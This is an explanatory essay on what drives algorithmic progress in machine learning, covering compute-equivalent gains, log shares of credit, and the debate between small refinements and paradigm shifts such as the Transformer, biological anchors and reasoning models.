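# Small refinements or paradigm changes: what drives progress in machine learning, and how to measure what one innovation contributes

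## What the question asks, and how gains are counted

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. An early measurement used AlexNet, the neural network that was the best image classifier of 2012. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular later models and found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites that result and reports a similar trend in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

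For language models, the saving appears to be several-fold each year, though a writer in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, stresses how uncertain the estimates are. Researchers disagree about where the saving comes from. It could come from many small adjustments to existing methods, sometimes called dial-tweaking, or from a few changes of method large enough to be called paradigm shifts. Some of it may not come from algorithms at all, because many estimates also count gains from better training data. For this reason, the Epoch AI writer prefers the term "software progress" and thinks the common term "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer.

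### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text.

Performance is harder to measure. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Cross-entropy loss measures its average error: the more probability the model gave to the token that came next, the lower the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, regards progress on better compressors as the key to understanding advances in AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model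 capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss does not measure what a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving science problems. This omission is growing, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

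The alternative to loss is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Researchers turn to benchmarks when loss would give an unfair comparison. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on text collections from different years. Loss on any one collection could not rank those models fairly, so Patel and Han used benchmark scores and accepted noisier results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, and it combines many of them into a single scale of capability to follow longer trends.

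A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of data, or from its training compute. Ho and colleagues start from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the irreducible part of it, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors due to finite model size and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, and the formula gives it a loss of 2.58. Making the model and the data each ten times larger multiplies the compute by a hundred and lowers the loss to 2.13, which removes about half of the loss above E.

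### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose somebody invents a method that reaches the same loss of 2.58 with half the compute, 0.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Its compute-equivalent gain is 2. A developer who adopts it and still uses the full 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That larger figure is the effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over an earlier method.

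Measuring gains in compute makes different kinds of improvement comparable. In the example, doubling the compute lowers the loss from 2.58 to about 2.49, which means little to people who don't work with such numbers. Benchmark scores are also hard to compare with one another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare gains such as ten percent greater accuracy on a mathematics benchmark and ten percent lower perplexity by converting both into training compute. They designed their method for techniques added after training, such as giving a model a web browser. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, first without the technique and then with it, and estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score. The gain is C′/C. They warn that a gain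 of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful as five times as much training, because extra training tends to help across many tasks, while a technique often helps with only a few.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a more general definition for training methods. Let A be the old method, called the reference algorithm, and A′ the new one. The gain over A is a function f(C) such that A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C. A single number describes the gain only if f is constant; otherwise, a gain measured at one compute budget may not hold at another. If A stops improving at some level of performance, no amount of compute will take it higher, so the gain has no finite value above that level.

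### Why gains multiply, and why shares need logarithms

If one change halves the compute needed for a given result and another cuts it to a third, a developer who adopts both should need a sixth of the original compute. Gains therefore multiply, but small ones compound more slowly than one might expect. Ten changes of 1.2x each give a combined gain of about 6.2x, and it takes thirteen to exceed a single change of 10x.

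Dividing the credit is less obvious. If a training run uses 100 units of compute, applying both the 10x change and the ten small ones reduces that to 1.6 units, a total gain of about 62x. If the large change comes first, it saves 90 units and the small changes save about 8. If the small changes come first, they save about 84 units and the large one saves fewer than 15. Changing the order almost reverses the credit, even though the innovations and the final amount of compute are the same.

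Logarithms remove this dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition. An innovation's log share is the logarithm of its own gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. In the example, the 10x change has a log share of 56 percent and the ten small changes together have 44 percent, whichever comes first. Ho and colleagues calculate the log share of the Transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use. They put its gain at about 7x within a total of about 20,000x over nine years, and log 7 divided by log 20,000 is roughly 20 percent. Dividing 7 by 20,000 would give the Transformer less than a tenth of one percent. If progress is exponential, a log share of 20 percent corresponds to nearly two of the nine years.

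All of this assumes that gains multiply, but Gundlach and colleagues point to exceptions. Adam, an optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts the parameters), saves compute for Transformers, whereas most of the best LSTMs, an older network design, used other optimizers. The value of a change can depend on what it is combined with, and then even its log share depends on the combination used to measure the gain.

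### Refinements, paradigms and model types

A small refinement is a change within an existing method. Language models have gone through many while remaining recognisably Transformers. Developers replaced one activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to its intermediate values, with SwiGLU, for a gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured at 1.17x. Developers also switched from sinusoidal to rotary encodings to represent word order, and tried different learning-rate schedules, which set how large the parameter adjustments are as training goes on.

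A paradigm change replaces one kind of method with another. The standard example in language models is the move from recurrent networks to Transformers after 2017. A recurrent network (the LSTM is the best-known type) reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. A Transformer computes the relation between each pair of tokens in the passage instead of keeping a running memory.

The word "paradigm" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In its narrowest sense, it meant a solved problem that a scientific community accepts as a model for further work, which he called an exemplar. Kuhn described long periods of "normal science", in which researchers extend the scope and precision of their paradigm, and occasional revolutions, in which too many anomalies have accumulated and the field adopts a different paradigm. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article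 in *Communications of the ACM*, applies this scheme to AI and finds four paradigms: expert systems built on hand-written rules, machine learning, deep learning, and recent general-purpose models.

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, prefer the term "model type". Their examples are neural networks, decision trees, support vector machines and graphical models. Commitment to a model type works much like a paradigm. It steers researchers towards certain problems and towards solutions that keep the model type intact, and leads them to build up what it needs, which for neural networks means large data sets and specialised chips. When a model fails, its supporters adjust its settings or blame a shortage of data. Dotan and Milli liken this to Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes, in which scientists revise auxiliary hypotheses to protect a core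 theory. Unlike a theory, however, a model type does not consist of hypotheses about the world, so no observation can refute it the way one might refute a law of motion.

Dotan and Milli argue that the rise of a model type also changes the tests by which researchers judge success. In their example, the rise of deep learning brought more evaluation with abundant data and compute, where deep learning does best. This matters for a compute-equivalent gain, which needs one test for both methods, because the choice of test can favour one of them. Whether a change counts as a refinement or a revolution also depends partly on how finely one divides the methods. The move from LSTMs to Transformers is the change most people would name first as a paradigm shift in language modelling, but both are neural networks, so Dotan and Milli's classification places them within a single model type. The article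 in *Communications of the ACM* likewise describes the Transformer as part of deep learning.

### Size, kind and timing

The contrast between small refinements and paradigm changes combines three questions about progress. The first, about size, is whether a few innovations account for most of the total log gain or many account for a little each. The second, about kind, is whether an innovation introduces a different sort of method or adjusts an old one. The third, about timing, is whether performance improves smoothly or in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues are right to list size and timing as separate questions at the start of their paper, because an answer to one of the three does not settle the others.

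The size of a gain does not always match the size of the change to the model. A mixture-of-experts model is a considerable redesign that splits parts of the network into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from existing comparisons that its gain in training is at most about 2x. Ho and colleagues note that even the Transformer can be less efficient than the LSTM at small scales. Simple corrections can also bring large gains. In 2020 a scaling law by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues led developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and comparatively little into more text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced the earlier error to small test models,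 an incomplete count of parameters and one badly chosen training setting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the episode as one mistake that the field took until 2022 to correct. The correction added no new component to any model, and Ho and colleagues calculate that it cut compute by a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time.

The timing of gains also doesn't show whether they came from small refinements or a large innovation. A developer can save up dozens of refinements and release them in one model, which produces a jump. A single large innovation can produce a smooth curve if its gain grows with compute, because compute budgets have grown steadily, by about 4.1x a year for notable models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models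 since GPT-3.5. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The break could have come from a new method, a set of refinements, better data or more compute. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes a version of its analysis that interpolates between record-setting models.

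One view is that most of the saving in compute comes from many small refinements, and another is that it comes from a few large changes, above all the Transformer. A third view is that most of it comes from better data and growing compute rather than from either kind of innovation. Patel and Han, for instance, attribute a 12.0x gain between 2019 and 2025 to data and only 3.7x to changes in the models.

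## The case that progress comes from many small refinements

### Innovation in other fields

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that AI should progress as most technologies do, through many small innovations. He uses "lumpiness" to mean the share of innovation's total value that comes from a few large innovations. He reads the research on innovation as showing that lumpiness is usually low. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, but sees no evidence that AI is one of them.

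Robin Hanson gives the example of locomotives in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. As he remembers the records, which go back to about 1800, the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. He argues that a big idea rarely works without many smaller ideas to make it practical. These take time to arrive, so the benefit of the big idea comes gradually. But if the small ideas would have been useless without the big one, smooth progress doesn't show that they deserve most of the credit.

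Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance in large jumps, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. This 2017 Go program outplayed its predecessors without using the human knowledge built into them. Hanson replied that one very large earthquake should not much change estimates of how common large earthquakes are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. In the interview he granted that the earlier AlphaGo was a large jump, but thought it was in line with the previous seventy years of computing. His earthquake comparison works only if AI innovations come in the same mix of sizes as innovations elsewhere, which is the point in dispute.

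### Citations as a test

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to test how much of a field's progress comes from a few large advances. Larger advances should attract more citations, so the more a field depends on them, the larger the share of citations a few papers should receive. He expected citations in recent machine learning to be about as concentrated as in other fields.

He relied on a finding by Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) in *Universality of citation distributions*. They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. After this adjustment, fields as different as nuclear physics and developmental biology nearly followed the same lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, here with a variance of 1.3. Cybernetics, the only computer science category in their sample, fitted it too. In this distribution, the top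 1 percent of papers receive about 12 percent of all citations, the top fifth about 62 percent, and the bottom half about 13 percent. Hanson describes citations as "not that lumpy", which is fair if it means that no handful of papers dominates a field, although a minority of papers still receives most of the citations.

The regularity is also less general than he supposed. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan tested it on a large scale in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (2011) and found that many fields have fairly similar citation distributions, but quite a few do not.

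More recent data go partly against Hanson's prediction. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It measured citation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper receives them all. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, then rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before easing slightly. The curve Hanson relied on has a Gini coefficient of about 0.58, so computer science started close to what he considered normal. If citations kept their lognormal shape, the rise to 0.69 would have increased the top 1 percent of papers' share of citations from about 13 to about 19 percent.

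This does not prove that contributions to machine learning became more unequal. The figures cover all of computer science, and Lu and colleagues did not compare its citation inequality with that of other fields over the same years. They interpret the change as a narrowing of attention. The vocabulary of abstracts became more concentrated at the same time, and 54 percent of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI. Many newcomers citing the same few papers would raise the Gini coefficient even if those papers had contributed no more than earlier ones.

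Citations are a poor proxy for contribution in other ways too. Radicchi and colleagues warn that a citation often does not reflect the merit of the cited work. Papers with many citations tend to attract more, which produces inequality even among papers of equal value. Citations could also hide real differences in value. If researchers cite the best paper in their field most, whether it is twice or a hundred times as valuable as the next, every field will have the same citation curve, however uneven its progress is. Hanson considered this and thought it unlikely.

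Another objection is that companies keep their most valuable results secret. Hanson answered that people who call machine learning lumpy point to published results, so published results are the right place to look. This was a good answer to an argument about AlphaGo Zero, but it is weaker for language models because developers now keep many of their training methods secret.

### Crowded fields

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how many people work on a problem. When a goal is obviously valuable, many people pursue it and find the easy, large improvements early. Further gains then take a lot of work. He therefore expects most progress in a field with heavy spending to be gradual by most measures. The Wright brothers fit this account. They had few competitors because the first aeroplanes had little commercial value, and aircraft transformed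 travel only after decades of further investment.

One critic objected that the prediction depends on how one defines a "field". In 1903 few people worked on heavier-than-air flight, but many worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Small start-ups also sometimes beat large companies in busy industries. After any such surprise, a defender of the theory can say that the winner was working in an uncrowded part of the field. The critic added that small improvements may cause crowding, rather than the reverse, because a field that offers many small, profitable improvements will attract many people. A crowd would then be evidence about the kind of progress a field is making now, but would not rule out a large idea later.

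Christiano replied that the same could be said of many other technologies, such as solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. If neglected ideas often overturned crowded industries, we would see it in the history of technology, but he thinks such cases account for a very small share of total progress. He also argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the one it replaces. In an important field, people notice it and invest in it well before it takes the lead, so it overtakes the old approach through continuous improvement. As the field grows, the advances that can still appear without warning become smaller relative to the whole.

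The historical record gives his reply some support but does not settle the matter. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, lists ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. Because the project searched for such events, its totals show that large jumps happen but not how rare they are.

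Christiano's reply also limits what his argument can show, because a new method that overtakes an old one smoothly may still be responsible for most of the progress that follows. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within twenty years. His argument is therefore stronger on the timing of progress than on the size of the innovations behind it.

He has also doubted that good algorithms take long to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a thought experiment of his from 2018. He thought twenty good graduate students from 1990 could plausibly come close to the best machine learning of 2017 within three years if they had a large budget and the hardware, software tools and data of 2017. If so, the refinements of those 27 years were numerous but not very hard to find, and much of the progress depended on better hardware and data.

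### Six domains before 2013

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace looked for evidence of gradual progress in the records of individual problems in satisfiability solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and progress fairly smooth on the scale of years, and that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Her study predates almost all progress in language models, so it is best read as historical evidence.

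| Problem | Average progress | How even it was |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | Some problems took almost as long two years later, others a tiny fraction of the time |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades, roughly half from hardware | Smooth on the scale of years since the 1960s, except in the last five |
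| Go | About one stone (a unit of handicap) a year over three decades, roughly half from hardware | Fairly consistent over periods of a few years |
| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year over two decades, with hardware's part unclear | Fairly consistent over periods of a few years |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) | Speed roughly doubled each year on the same hardware | Some software versions brought over five times as much progress as others |
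| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Faster recent progress on some vision tasks |

A gain of 50 Elo points means that a chess program would score about 57 percent against its predecessor from the year before. That is a modest step, and forty of them in a row look like the result of many small improvements. Averages can mislead, however, since the gain of 5 to 15 percent a year in satisfiability varied enormously between problems. Grace also cautions that people tend to single out problems such as integer programming because progress on them has already been fast. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her comparison with hardware but gives it low confidence.

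Grace's section on vision includes a clear exception. In a 2013 email, the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun wrote that AlexNet had won the previous year's ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15 percent, when everyone else was at 25 percent. He said the method was his own old convolutional network with "a few tricks". He credited the success to a very efficient program for graphics chips, which cut training to about a week, and to eight months of trying out adjustments. On his account, a collection of refinements to an old method produced a sudden jump. Relatedly, Hanson thinks image recognition departs much less from its trend once one allows for the extra hardware and other resources used.

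Broader measures also look smooth. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) combined patents, publications and machine learning benchmarks into an index and found exponential growth at roughly constant rates over long periods. A steady stream of small innovations would produce such a curve, but so would large ones arriving at regular intervals, especially in an index that averages over many tasks.

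### Compute multipliers

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds many "compute multipliers", his term for roughly what the previous section called compute-equivalent gains. These are often small (about 1.2x), sometimes medium-sized (about 2x) and occasionally very large (about 10x). His team estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress was worth about 1.68x a year, and he guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4x.

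A company that found only small multipliers of 1.2x would need eight of them to reach 4x in a year, since eight compound to 4.3x. Two medium-sized multipliers would also be enough, as would one medium-sized and four small ones. A single 10x multiplier equals about twenty months of progress at 4x a year.

By this arithmetic, Amodei's description is weaker support for small refinements than it may seem. Suppose a company finds one 10x multiplier every three years and makes up the rest with small ones. It would find about ten small multipliers for each large one, yet the large one would have a log share of 55 percent. If the 10x multiplier came only every five years, its share would be 33 percent. Whether large or small multipliers contribute more therefore depends on how often "once in a while" is, which Amodei does not say. He also discusses reinforcement learning for reasoning, which became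 a focus of the industry in 2024, under a separate heading, "shifting the paradigm".

Amodei's discussion of DeepSeek is better evidence for the refinement view. He attributed the Chinese company's low training costs, which many people saw as a breakthrough, mostly to good engineering, such as better management of the memory a model uses while reading text. He considered the result to be on the existing trend at best. As the head of a competitor, he had reasons to play it down, but he could observe the trend he cited firsthand.

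In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes doubts the figure of 4x a year, which would multiply to about 16,000x over seven years. Even on a cautious reading, he thinks, Amodei's claim implies at least 3,000x. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, total about 10x. He suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice. Amodei includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips and says that new generations of hardware have "the same effect".

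In one of Byrnes's examples, a company has 60 percent utilisation, meaning that training achieves 60 percent of its chips' peak speed. The company doubles its number of chips, which makes communication between them harder, and utilisation falls to 40 percent until its engineers restore it to 60. The engineers may call their work a 1.5x multiplier. But the company has only twice as much useful computing power as before, while multiplying the 2x growth in chips by the 1.5x improvement gives 3x. In his other example, a company buys chips that can work with less precise numbers and adapts its training to them, which lowers the cost by a factor of 1.3. An outsider would already have counted that saving as better hardware.

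Commenters on Byrnes's post raised several points in Amodei's defence:

- Amodei was guessing the rate in 2025 and did not apply it to earlier years. At the 2020 rate of 1.68x, seven years would give only about 38x. Byrnes accepted the correction but doubted that progress had sped up so much, since easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. A commenter answered that the number of researchers had grown.
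- His multipliers may include better training data, which would make 4x easier to believe. Byrnes thought that Amodei's wording suggested otherwise.
- Byrnes's low estimate relied on a study by Gundlach and colleagues that tested only a few innovations. One commenter put the number the field had produced at more than forty and credited one of them, the optimizer Muon, with about 2x by itself. One of the researchers replied that their study deliberately stopped in mid-2023.

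The same commenter collected published utilisation figures, which range from 30 percent in 2019 to 55 percent for one system in 2024, with Meta's Llama 4 at 39 percent in 2025. These figures support Byrnes on the main point, since engineers have worked hard to keep utilisation from falling as clusters grow but have not made each chip much more productive. If Amodei's 4x includes this work, forecasters should not multiply the 4x by the growth in computing power.

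Byrnes also compared his estimate with nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware explains about 6x of this 600x saving. The remaining 100x, which includes gains from better data, is about 1.9x a year over seven years. This is a rough check, because a small model may not benefit from every improvement that helps a large one. Byrnes stresses that he has never trained a language model, whereas Amodei can see his company's unpublished results.

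### The Transformer as an assembly of parts

Defenders of the refinement view argue that even the Transformer, the obvious counterexample, was not a single step. Attention, the operation that lets a network weigh some words more heavily than others, appeared three years before the Transformer and was already important in machine translation. Self-attention, which relates the words of one passage to each other, also came earlier, as did skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer and make deep networks easier to train. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer replaced the recurrent network with attention, but it also introduced or combined several smaller ideas, such as running many attention operations in parallel.

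The record of performance fits this account. Epoch AI's graph of language models' perplexity over time shows no sudden drop when the Transformer arrives. The trend may become steeper, but by less than a factor of two compared with the best LSTMs up to 2016, and a change in how perplexity is measured in the graph could explain even that. LSTMs had also been improving predictably with scale. Defenders of the refinement view accept that some changes were more abrupt. One defender cites neural machine translation, which from 2014 quickly overtook complex hand-designed systems.

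Listing the parts of an invention does not show that each part deserves equal credit. A critic of Hanson gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which depended on many small advances. None of them produced any explosion alone, but together they produced one equal to 22,000 tons of TNT. The comparison is not exact, because attention was useful before 2017, but the decision to build a whole network around it may still have contributed more than any of the parts. The smooth perplexity curve does not rule this out, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with compute and could have appeared gradually as developers trained larger models.

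## The case that progress comes from a few large changes

People who credit progress to a few large changes accept that refinements help. They argue that refinements can improve each kind of method only up to a limit, and that a new kind of method raises that limit. The best-known dispute over this view is about a forecast of when AI would transform the world.

### The biological anchors forecast

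In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with as great an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

Cotra guessed that an AI comparable to the human brain would perform about 10^16 operations per second. She used scaling laws to estimate that training it with 2020 methods would take between 10^30 and 10^36 FLOP, depending on how long the system must wait to learn whether an action succeeded. She combined these figures with other "anchors" from biology, such as the computation a brain performs during childhood (about 10^24 FLOP) and the computation of all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history (about 10^41 FLOP). Assuming cheaper chips, larger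 budgets and better algorithms, she estimated a 10 percent chance that a developer could pay for that much training by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052.

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a fixed result every two to three years, a gain of about 1.3x a year. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet finding, which implied a halving every sixteen months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on an image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Transformative AI might also need advances on several separate problems, such as vision and language. She distinguished this steady progress from "breakthrough" progress, which would make an impossible training task feasible. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

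### Old methods with more compute

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the forecast in an imagined dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, depends on how much hardware exists, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they would need to build AGI with that knowledge. Of the three, he argued, only the amount of hardware grows in a way that is easy to graph. He expected researchers to reach AGI by a method forecasters did not yet know, rather than by a version of the known method that needed less hardware.

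He tested Cotra's rate by applying it to past systems. If compute requirements halve only every two to three years, a developer using only techniques from before the Transformer should be able to match GPT-2, from 2019, with about twice its compute. A developer using only techniques available in 2006 should be able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its compute, and any deep learning result up to 2021 with about fifty times the compute it took.

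Yudkowsky found this absurd. In 2006 researchers could not train networks more than a few layers deep, because the signal that corrects each layer faded or exploded on its way back through the network. The winning entry in Netflix's 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models. According to him, nobody then had a standard way to improve a single model by using far more compute.

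Go is a stronger example for his case than GPT-2. If the old methods stop improving below AlphaGo's level, small savings in compute cannot make up the difference. Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's gain at about 7x, so an older network might have matched GPT-2 with several times the compute. That would count against a prediction of 2x, but it would not show that older networks were incapable of matching GPT-2.

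Astral Codex Ten reproduces several replies to Yudkowsky. Mark Xu suggested that every method has a range of compute within which more compute helps, and that returns fall steeply above it. A new method may be only modestly better within the old method's range, and its main advantage is that its own range is wider. Xu therefore accepted that old methods cannot reach modern results, but he still gave hardware most of the credit because the new methods mattered mainly by letting developers use more of it. Carl Shulman added that researchers tend to develop a new paradigm once they have enough compute to experiment with it. If so, large changes are necessary for progress but seldom limit its pace.

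Paul Christiano's figures for computer chess suggest that the relative contributions of software and hardware depend heavily on the level of performance chosen. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about one fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000. At the 1995 level, then, better hardware contributed several times more than better software. Software looks far more important at the 2015 level, because the old programs do not scale up to it.

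In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, doubted that a new paradigm was as likely as Yudkowsky thought. He argued that deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that paradigms may have changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress. He also objected that Yudkowsky's essay gave the impression that Cotra assumed modern methods would lead to transformative AI. Karnofsky regarded her model as a way to put bounds on when transformative AI would arrive.

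### How the forecast fared

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Using figures John Crox compiled from Epoch AI, he compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened since 2020. Effective compute had grown 10.7x a year, against the 3.6x she expected. Cotra had come close on spending and on the price of chips, but algorithmic progress was about 3.0x a year instead of 1.3x. On a log scale, this gap accounts for about three quarters of the error. Over six years, 1.3x a year compounds to roughly 5x, and 3.0x a year to about 730x.

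Alexander blames the choice of AlexNet, because matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task and researchers had already made the obvious efficiency gains. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

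This outcome partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky was right that 2052 looked too late and that the assumed rate was too slow. He had also written that even a small paradigm change within deep learning would upset the forecast if it more than halved costs in two years. At 3.0x a year, costs halve in under eight months.

Yudkowsky's explanation has done less well. Alexander finds that a forecaster could treat every change so far as ordinary algorithmic progress, and he notes that the scaling laws have mostly held. Yudkowsky expected AGI early, either because deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or because researchers would replace it. So far, events have followed the first course. He also suspected that the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of 2021, would stall at about the level of GPT-4. Later models without reasoning training did improve on GPT-4, but developers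 had changed more than the models' size, so the improvement doesn't test his exact guess.

The outcome does not show whether a few innovations or many produced the 3.0x. One commenter on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten doubted that the outcome is much evidence about algorithms at all. The commenter suggested that social pressure had favoured a date around 2050, and that Cotra might have adjusted some other number if she had assumed faster progress. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study to work from and so had little freedom. The commenter answered that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she listed about five changes to the model, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

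### Ceilings

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes makes a different case for large changes. He describes two schools of thought. The first holds that people who try to do something in machine learning quickly come close to the best that their hardware and data allow, and that only a paradigm change takes them further, because it replaces the task with a different one. The second expects thousands of person-years of work to keep turning up improvements that together save several orders of magnitude. Byrnes mostly belongs to the first school, which he loosely associates with Christiano. Christiano can therefore support the refinement view on the timing of progress, as the previous section described, and still support Byrnes on the limits of refinement.

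The limit on gains from refinement is clearest in engineering. Byrnes guesses that, with the chips and the training setup held fixed, a hasty first program might leave a factor of 20 to gain, and that perhaps a factor of 3 would remain after several months of work. Eventually the gains run out, because a chip cannot exceed its peak speed and a number cannot take up less than one bit.

Learning algorithms have no such obvious limit, so Byrnes relies on his estimate that refinements since 2018 have saved about 10x. He allows 2x or 3x for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes together, and another 2x for techniques that Gundlach and colleagues did not study. That is about 30 percent a year, almost exactly the rate that Cotra assumed for all algorithmic progress. If Byrnes is right, refinement went at about the pace she expected, and most of the difference between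 1.3x and 3.0x came from something other than refinement.

However, progress as slow as tenfold in eight years could continue for a long time without reaching a ceiling, and that estimate may be too low. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a commenter's reply to Byrnes, compares three families of models, including Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT from 2023. It reports a gain of more than 10x on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, without synthetic data or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). That gain on one benchmark would account for all the progress Byrnes's estimate allows, though better selection of ordinary text could explain part of it.

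Byrnes also leaves some important advances out of his total because he does not think they fit on a scale of efficiency. One group let models handle long texts. The original Transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but its memory needs made long ones too slow to be practical. A modification in 2019 solved this but lowered quality somewhat, and later modifications recovered most of the loss. Each took the form of a refinement, but together they let models do something new. Byrnes also leaves out training on human feedback, the use of images and sound, and long reasoning before an answer. These additions come closest to his idea of doing something different, so leaving them out makes progress within the paradigm look smaller without showing the value of the new abilities.

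### A break in the trend

If a new kind of method raises the limit on what models can achieve, we might expect progress to speed up when it arrives. A recent case in language models is OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

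Epoch AI measured the effect of reasoning models with its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the thirteen record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The line for models without reasoning rises by 6 points a year and the line for reasoning models by 14. A gain of 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, takes about three years at the slower rate and less than a year and a half at the faster one.

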